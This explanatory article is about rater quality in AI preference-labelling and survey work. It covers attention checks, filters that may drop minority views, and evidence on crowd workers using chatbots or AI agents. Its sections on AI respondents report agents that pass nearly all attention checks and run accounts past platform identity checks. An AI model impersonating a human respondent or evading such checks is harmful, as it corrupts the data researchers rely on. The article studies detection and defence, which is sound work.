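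One method, an autoencoder, is a neural network that compresses each person's answers into a few numbers and then reconstructs them. People whose answers it reconstructs badly are suspected of carelessness. Another method, a Chow–Liu tree, links questions whose answers predict each other and calculates how probable each person's full set of answers is. In an invented example with ten schoolchildren, a tall, heavy boy of 15 to 17 in high school gets a probability of about 5.5 percent. A short, heavy girl of 12 to 14 in high school gets 0.4 percent, so she would rank as more suspicious.

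Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis measured accuracy mainly with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen careless person ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen attentive one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The tree was the most consistently accurate method, with AUCs from 0.52 to 0.88 depending on the survey and the check. The last column below shows the results when a researcher flags as many people as failed the check.

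| Survey | People who failed the check | AUC of the tree | Share of flagged people who had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 6 of 308 (2%) | 0.88 | 50% |
| Political attitudes in California | 975 of 2,725 (36%) | 0.80 | 69% |
| Releasing prisoners during the pandemic, one of two checks | 165 of 860 (19%) | 0.73 | 46% |
| COVID-19 misinformation, one of four checks | 68 of 853 (8%) | 0.67 | 31% |
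| Working conditions on MTurk, one of two checks | 161 of 2,277 (7%) | 0.58 | 12% |

The best AUC comes from a survey in which only six people failed the check, so the California result is more reliable. Even there, 31 percent of the people the method flagged had passed the check. Some of them may have been careless anyway, because attention checks can miss careless people. But these results are too weak to justify withholding someone's pay.

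The approach worked better on surveys where the models predicted people's answers well, with a correlation of 0.69 across the nine surveys. The number of people and the number of questions made no clear difference. Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis conclude that careless people are easiest to find when several questions measure the same thing, as in a personality test.

Preference comparisons often lack that structure. A rater's choice between two sets of seminar tips reveals little about which medical answer they will prefer, and in many datasets only one person labels each item. To use this method, a requester would probably have to give all raters a shared set of related comparisons. The surveys tested here contained no comparisons of AI responses, so it's unclear how much that would help.

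### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues had to check 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India when they built Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons. They told raters to rely only on their own opinions and not to consider what the company might value. Because the dataset was meant to collect those opinions, most items could not have an answer key. The raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education, so they had less reason to rush than people paid per item.

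Each rater began with ten training tasks, each a conversation with several turns. In this phase, 9.4 percent of the tasks were attention tests, in which only one response was relevant to the prompt. For example, if the prompt asked for an essay for a school science project, one response was an essay and the others were a recipe, a joke and text about booking a Mediterranean cruise. Raters who failed two or more tests had to leave.

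With tests making up 9.4 percent of ten tasks, each rater got slightly less than one test on average. Unless some raters got several, the two-failure rule can't have caught many people during training. Zhang and colleagues also required each group of 500 raters to pass at least 85 percent of its tests before moving on. This rule was fairly lenient too, because a person clicking at random among four responses passes a quarter of the tests. A group could reach 85 percent with a fifth of its members clicking at random, as long as everyone else made no mistakes.

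Zhang and colleagues used written explanations to check each rater more closely. During training, raters had to explain every choice, and auditors graded the explanations from a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations. A group could continue only if at least 85 percent of its explanations were of medium or high quality. In the main phase, raters explained 28 percent of their choices. The researchers removed people who repeatedly wrote poor explanations, copied and pasted them, or seemed to have used AI to write them.

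Over the whole project, they removed more than 350 people who had failed multiple quality or performance checks. That is about a tenth of the number who contributed to the dataset. The figure includes people removed for reasons other than the attention tests, such as bad explanations, so it isn't a failure rate for those tests.

Asking raters to explain their choices lets them justify an unpopular one, which they can't do with a click alone. A rater who prefers the seminar list might write that numbered tips are easier to review on the train, and an auditor who prefers the paragraph can still see that the rater has read both. But explanations take time to write and grade, and auditors have to avoid marking an explanation as poor just because they dislike the view it expresses.

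### Do filters remove minority views?

A check removes minority views only if holding such a view makes a person more likely to fail it. Someone with unusual religious or political values can still tell a science essay from a joke, so the attention tests in Community Alignment are unlikely to exclude people for their views. The language requirement may be more of a problem. Everyone had to write their explanations in English so that managers could audit them, and an auditor could mistake weak English for low effort. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the data may not represent people who speak no English. They also report that raters over 55 had serious trouble with the software and often needed help by video call. Losing these people could narrow the range of opinions in the data, even if no check tested for opinions.

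Filters that compare raters with each other are riskier. Like an expert's inspection, they can rank a dissenter below someone who answers at random, in which case any cutoff that removes the random rater also removes the dissenter. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) compares methods for finding spammers, people who submit worthless labels, in subjective tasks. Many methods were about equally accurate, but some were far more likely to remove honest people who disagreed. With most methods, removing more people reduced the variety of opinions without making spammer detection more accurate.

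These methods did poorly partly because they look for unusual raters, and most spammers weren't unusual. Their labels had much the same distribution as those of good raters, and the few spammers the methods could reliably identify tended to repeat a fixed pattern. Honest raters were often more random, so pattern-based detection also risks flagging them. Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis argue that a minority with coherent views still produces answers a model can learn, but they concede that incoherent answers sometimes reflect a genuine minority perspective. They recommend that a person review anyone the program flags, since someone unusual, like the short girl in high school from their example, may be honest.

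There is also evidence that low agreement can be a sign of carelessness in subjective work. *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (2019) tests CrowdTruth on judgements of whether sentences are toxic. CrowdTruth scores raters by their agreement with others, while allowing for unclear items. The researchers hand-checked the labels of 60 raters with very high or very low scores. The low scorers had given random labels, and the high scorers mostly valid ones. But the researchers decided for themselves which labels were valid, and they did not check raters with middling scores.

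The two results are compatible if most raters with the very lowest scores are careless and honest dissenters are more common among those who score slightly higher. That would explain why *Balancing Quality and Variation* finds that filters work best when they remove only a small percentage of raters.

Another option is to model disagreement between groups directly. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a statistical method that uses raters' backgrounds to separate systematic disagreement from spam. It also shows that standard models of rater quality can underrate good raters when groups really disagree. In simulations, the new method could usually tell disagreement from spam, but it overestimated disagreement when there was very little and underestimated it when there was a lot. Its accuracy for the minority group fell by an average of 4.2 percent as the share of spam rose from zero to 25 percent. Some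 items had too few minority raters to distinguish disagreement from spam. The method also can't protect raters whose views are unusual within their own group.

A requester can use low agreement to decide which raters to check, and other evidence to decide which to remove. If a rater often disagrees with the rest, the requester can repeat some items on which that rater had a strong preference, swapping the order of the responses in half of them. A rater who reads the responses will mostly choose the same ones again, while one who picks at random will contradict their earlier choices about half the time.

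## Raters who let an AI answer

A rater who gives every comparison to a chatbot can still choose the same response when a pair is shown again with its sides swapped. The chatbot's choice depends on the text of both responses, so the rater's answers are coherent even though the rater has judged nothing. A check can catch someone who flips a coin or always clicks left, but the chatbot's answers look much like careful work.

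Attention checks don't help much against AI answers. In November 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood reported an AI respondent that passed 99.8 percent of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials, according to the abstract in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). Comprehension questions have the same weakness. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave three commercial chatbots the comprehension question from their own survey, and all three answered correctly.

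Golden questions fail because a clear item is clear to an AI too. Suppose a rater judges a share η of the items carefully and gives the rest to an AI that gets a share a of the golden questions right. A requester who assumes the coin-flip model will estimate

$$\hat{\eta} = 2\left[\eta + (1-\eta)a\right] - 1$$

If the AI gets 98 percent of golden questions right, a rater who judges nothing gets an estimated commitment level of 0.96.

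Choosing golden questions by a reward model's certainty may make this worse. Liu, Cai and colleagues found that reward models agreed with existing labels most often on the pairs where the models were most certain. If chatbots follow the same pattern, they make the fewest mistakes on the pairs chosen as golden questions. For example, an AI might match careful people on 98 percent of the golden pairs but only 75 percent of the ordinary ones, so its golden score would overstate how well it does on the rest. This is an inference, since Liu and colleagues didn't test raters who used chatbots.

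Real AI users may do less well than this. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67 percent of suspected AI users answered the comprehension question correctly, compared with 91 percent of everyone else. They suggest that some people use a chatbot for the written answers and click through the multiple-choice questions carelessly. But their figures imply that 41 of the 46 suspected AI users came from MTurk, while nearly everyone else came from Prolific, so the gap may mostly reflect differences between the two platforms.

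### Consulting, delegating and running accounts

An AI can end up answering in several ways, and evidence about one is of little use for judging the others. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish people who consult a chatbot on some answers, people who give an AI agent a link and let it complete the task, and agents that run accounts with no person involved. An agent that runs its own account also has to get past the platform's identity checks and build a believable history.

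*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (Lin, 2026), a review published in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*, divides the problem slightly differently. Partial mediation means consulting a chatbot, and full delegation means leaving the whole task to an AI. Lin adds "spillover", in which the presence of AI changes how people answer even when they don't use it. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, give the example of a person who trusts a partner in an online game less because the partner might be an AI.

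Lin considers text-heavy tasks the most vulnerable, and supervised or identity-checked settings less so. Preference comparisons are hard to classify because raters read a lot of text but answer with only a click.

### How often people consult a chatbot

The best-known estimate comes from *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), which studied a task that makes AI use tempting. In July 2023, the researchers asked 168 Prolific workers to summarise medical abstracts in at least 100 words, without telling them whether they could use AI. Using a program trained to tell human summaries from AI ones, they estimated that 33 to 35 percent of the summaries were AI-written. The program flagged 55 percent of summaries by workers who had copied text, but only 9 percent of the others. It had no information about copying, so this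 difference suggests that it was detecting real AI use.

A much larger study found a much lower rate. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. They matched chat times to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had supplied or materially added to an answer in 7,100 of the submissions, or 1 percent, and they detected no rise in the rate over the period.

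An AI model classified the chats, and it agreed with a human coder on 88 percent of the submissions in a test sample. It can't have missed much use of ChatGPT, because people sent ChatGPT any message during only 1.8 percent of submissions. They could have used another AI service, though, since about three quarters of them used one more than once a month, and Sehgal and colleagues didn't have those histories. But choosing weekly ChatGPT users probably made the measured rate of ChatGPT use higher than it would be across Prolific as a whole.

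The two results are compatible if people ask AI for help mainly with certain tasks. Of the 408 people, 68 percent had used ChatGPT on at least one submission, but 21 of them accounted for 64 percent of the assisted submissions. Assisted submissions were also more common in longer and better-paid studies. Much AI rating work is both, so the rate of assisted submissions there could well be above 1 percent.

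People use chatbots for more than writing, which gives a company collecting preferences some reason to worry. About 53 percent of the assisted submissions included help with choices, ratings or exact answers, and 55 percent included help with something subjective or personal, such as an attitude or an evaluation.

Asking people directly gives inconsistent results. Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific participants, and 11 percent of those asked outright said they had used AI to help complete a study. The others reported only how many statements on a list were true, so they didn't have to reveal which ones. Comparing lists with and without the statement about AI gave an estimate of 14 percent. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of around 800 Prolific participants in which about a third said they had used AI on open-ended questions. It is unclear why this figure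 is higher, since the question covered a narrower behaviour.

AI use also varies widely by platform. Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and MTurk in summer 2025, with about 50 people on each. They flagged people who copied the questions and pasted in outside text, pasted text into every open-ended answer, or admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8 percent of the Prolific group and 84 percent of the MTurk group.

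None of these studies looked at preference comparisons. The closest is probably *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (Aquilina, Li and Lin, 2026), which paid Prolific participants to judge how distressed the writers of Reddit posts were. The instructions banned AI, and the interface flagged anyone who copied a post. At the screening stage, it flagged 38 percent of those who began. That is high for a task answered with clicks, but copying a post doesn't prove that someone gave it to a chatbot.

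### How often agents do the work

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for AI agents on seven platforms in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first tried detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept five that these people rarely failed but AI agents often failed. The table shows how many respondents failed at least one of the five.

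| Where the respondents came from | Number | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

The difference in failure rates between the Prolific and in-person groups could be due to chance. If people online failed the tests by accident as often as those tested in person, and the tests caught every AI agent, then agents would make up about 4 percent of the Prolific sample and 40 percent of the MTurk sample. These estimates may be too high, because people who look up answers or paste in text can also fail. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

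Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, found fewer agents. They recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and flagged 11 to 16 percent on MTurk and 1 percent or less everywhere else. Even the flagged responses looked more like old-fashioned scripts than modern AI agents, because their quality was poor. When the researchers had real agents take the survey, the agents outperformed humans on nearly all measures, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Differences in data quality between humans on different platforms were several times larger than any effect of AI.

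None of this evidence establishes how many agents run accounts on their own. The tests can show that software probably filled in a survey, but not whether the account's owner started the software.

### The dispute over real panels

Since Westwood's experiment showed that an AI can complete a survey convincingly, researchers have argued about whether this happens in the panels they pay for. Early in 2026, Stefan Van der Stigchel and others suggested in *PNAS* that bots might explain odd response times in one of their Prolific datasets. Chetverikov objected in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (2026) that unusual response times don't imply bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted that their evidence was insufficient but still considered such studies vulnerable.

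Westwood and Samuel Frederick had replied to the original letter in the same issue of *PNAS*. They argued that AI contamination was already "real and substantial", citing typing speed and pasting in an audit of one platform. Rothschild and colleagues objected that this reply treated autonomous agents and people who consult chatbots as one problem. They also thought the reported rate was probably inflated, because there was no sign that the audit had used the usual measures against AI. They complained that Westwood had withheld the code for his AI respondent, and that the audit came without its questionnaire or sampling method.

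Of the five people who wrote that reply, Andrew Gordon works for Prolific and David Rothschild used to advise it. *PNAS* rejected the reply in May 2026, and the five published it themselves. Gordon and Rothschild also worked on the ten-platform study, which Prolific funded and which used Prolific's detection tool. The tool made no mistakes in a trial with 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. But the AI surveys came from only five agents, one of them built by Prolific, so the trial can't show how well the tool would detect an unfamiliar agent.

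Westwood declined an invitation to join that study. He told Retraction Watch that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and that nobody outside could verify it, because the company hadn't made the tool available to other researchers. Rothschild and colleagues made much the same complaint about his work.

The two sides disagree less about the present than the exchange suggests. Westwood told the Association for Psychological Science, for *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, that rushing through surveys for the reward is probably still the most common form of fraud. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found few signs of agents on Prolific and many on MTurk, which also fits a middle position. The low rates count only agents that the tests can recognise, so they could quickly go out of date.

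### What AI answers do to the labels

Random clicks weaken a preference without reversing it, but an AI can pull the labels in a particular direction. Suppose 60 percent of careful people prefer Response 1, and a fifth of the labels come from another source. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the resulting shares into these leads for Response 1:

| Source of the other 20% of labels | Labels for Response 1 | Lead in score |
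|---|---|---|
| More careful people | 60% | 0.41 |
| Coin flips | 58% | 0.32 |
| An AI that always picks Response 1 | 68% | 0.75 |
| An AI that always picks Response 2 | 48% | −0.08 |

In the last row, the reward model learns to give a higher score to the response that most people rejected. Collecting more labels in the same way won't help, because the new labels will have the same bias. If only 1 percent of the labels came from the AI, though, the share for Response 1 would move by at most 0.6 percentage points.

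The damage AI answers do therefore depends on how far the AI's choices differ from people's. In the study of distress by Aquilina and colleagues, open-weight models agreed with people only 31 to 44 percent of the time on posts where people saw little or no distress. The models mostly rated the distress too high. If raters had copied such a model, the dataset would have recorded its exaggerated ratings as the opinions of veterans or new mothers.

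An AI can influence raters even when they aren't cheating. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 raters labelled subjective material, some of them with suggestions from an AI. The suggestions didn't make raters faster, but they made them more confident and pulled their labels strongly towards the AI's. When the researchers used those labels to grade AI models, the models' scores rose by as much as 0.56 for some labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. A company that tests a model on labels its raters copied from a similar model would see the same kind of false improvement.

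AI answers can also look better than human ones. The summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues classified as AI-written kept 40 percent of the key terms in the abstracts, compared with 31 percent for the human summaries, but they were also much more alike. A requester who only wants good summaries might be happy with them, although it could get them more cheaply from the AI directly. But finding out how people summarise, or which answer they prefer, requires answers from people.

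Written explanations of a rater's choices also lose some of their value, because a chatbot can write a convincing one for either response.

### Bans and limits on copying

The easiest response is to tell people not to use AI. Veselovsky and colleagues tested this with 720 Prolific workers on the same summarising task. They combined the instruction with two obstacles to copying, showing some workers the abstract as an image and disabling copy and paste for others. The figures are the estimated shares of AI summaries.

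| Instruction | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

The direct request lowered the estimate by about 6 points on average, while the vaguer wording made no clear difference. Combining a direct request with either obstacle cut the estimate by over 40 percent. Each group had only about 80 people, so small differences between groups mean little. Chatbots have become better at reading images since 2023, so the obstacle that relies on images is probably weaker now.

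Asking workers not to use ChatGPT seems to have reduced admissions more than use. When nothing hindered copying, 15.8 percent of workers who were told nothing about AI later admitted using ChatGPT, compared with only 3 percent of those asked directly not to, although the estimated share of AI summaries barely fell. The direct request may also have had a drawback, since workers who received it and apparently wrote their own summaries kept fewer key terms.

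Xu and Malkin had 50 Prolific participants agree not to use AI and flagged none of them for using it, compared with four of 50 without the agreement. The groups are too small to show that the agreement caused the difference. On MTurk, they disabled copying and pasting instead. They estimate that at least 27.5 percent of those participants still used AI, compared with 84 percent in the other MTurk group, but blocking copying also removed their main way of detecting AI use. Another 29 percent gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

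A ban on AI also needs consequences. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions with a payment decision where the instructions visibly prohibited AI, and researchers had approved and paid for all 60. Across all AI-assisted submissions, the approval rate was 99.6 percent, about the same as for unassisted ones.

### Identity and account history

Platforms rely more on knowing who holds an account. CloudResearch requires a government ID and a matching selfie on its Connect platform, and monitors how people type and move the mouse. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, says the company verifies IDs, runs more than 50 checks before people can join, and guarantees researchers twice the cost of a response if they find an AI agent in their study. Research Live's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* adds that an agent would have to build a believable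 account over time, which is harder than passing one survey.

The low rates on Prolific fit this argument, but the platform comparisons did not isolate the effect of identity checks. Lin notes that nobody has independently validated the platforms' current measures against determined opponents. Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, investigated poor survey data and found that people buy and sell MTurk accounts. An ID check also doesn't stop an account's rightful owner from using a chatbot in another window.

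Stricter verification can also change who takes part. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, warn that undocumented workers, political minorities and others with reason to avoid a registry are the most likely to refuse biometric checks. A dataset meant to represent many kinds of people could lose some of them. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports that some researchers have given up on the problem and use experts or do the evaluation themselves, but that gives an even narrower range of opinion.

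A worker's history may be more useful for finding repeated AI use than for proving identity. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, leaving out the 21 heaviest AI users would have cut the rate of AI use from 1 percent to 0.4 percent. The researchers recommend combining evidence about each worker across many studies, since one assisted answer is hard to spot. They also note that Prolific's detector for chatbot help covers only open-ended answers, which leaves out about half of the assisted submissions they found.

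### Finding copied clicks

A click has no writing style to analyse, so requesters need other evidence. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose having an AI label the same items, then measuring how far raters agree with each other beyond what the AI's labels explain. Suppose the AI prefers the numbered list to the paragraph in 100 pairs of seminar tips, but most careful people prefer the paragraph in 30 of them. Two careful raters will disagree with the AI on many of the same pairs. A rater who copies the AI never disagrees with it, so that rater's labels give no information about other raters' labels beyond what the AI's labels already provide.

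The method needs several raters on the same items and a reasonable guess at which AI they use. It has theoretical guarantees under a model of how raters copy, and it detected low-effort cheating in real crowdsourcing data. But like other measures of agreement, it can also give a low score to a rater who honestly disagrees with the others.

Requesters could also use golden questions that careful people get right and current chatbots get wrong. A reward model is unlikely to find these, since it would probably be wrong or unsure about them too. People would have to write them and test them on several chatbots. Rilla and colleagues warn that checks that work against some models may fail against others, so requesters would have to retest the whole set on each new model and discard the questions it gets right.
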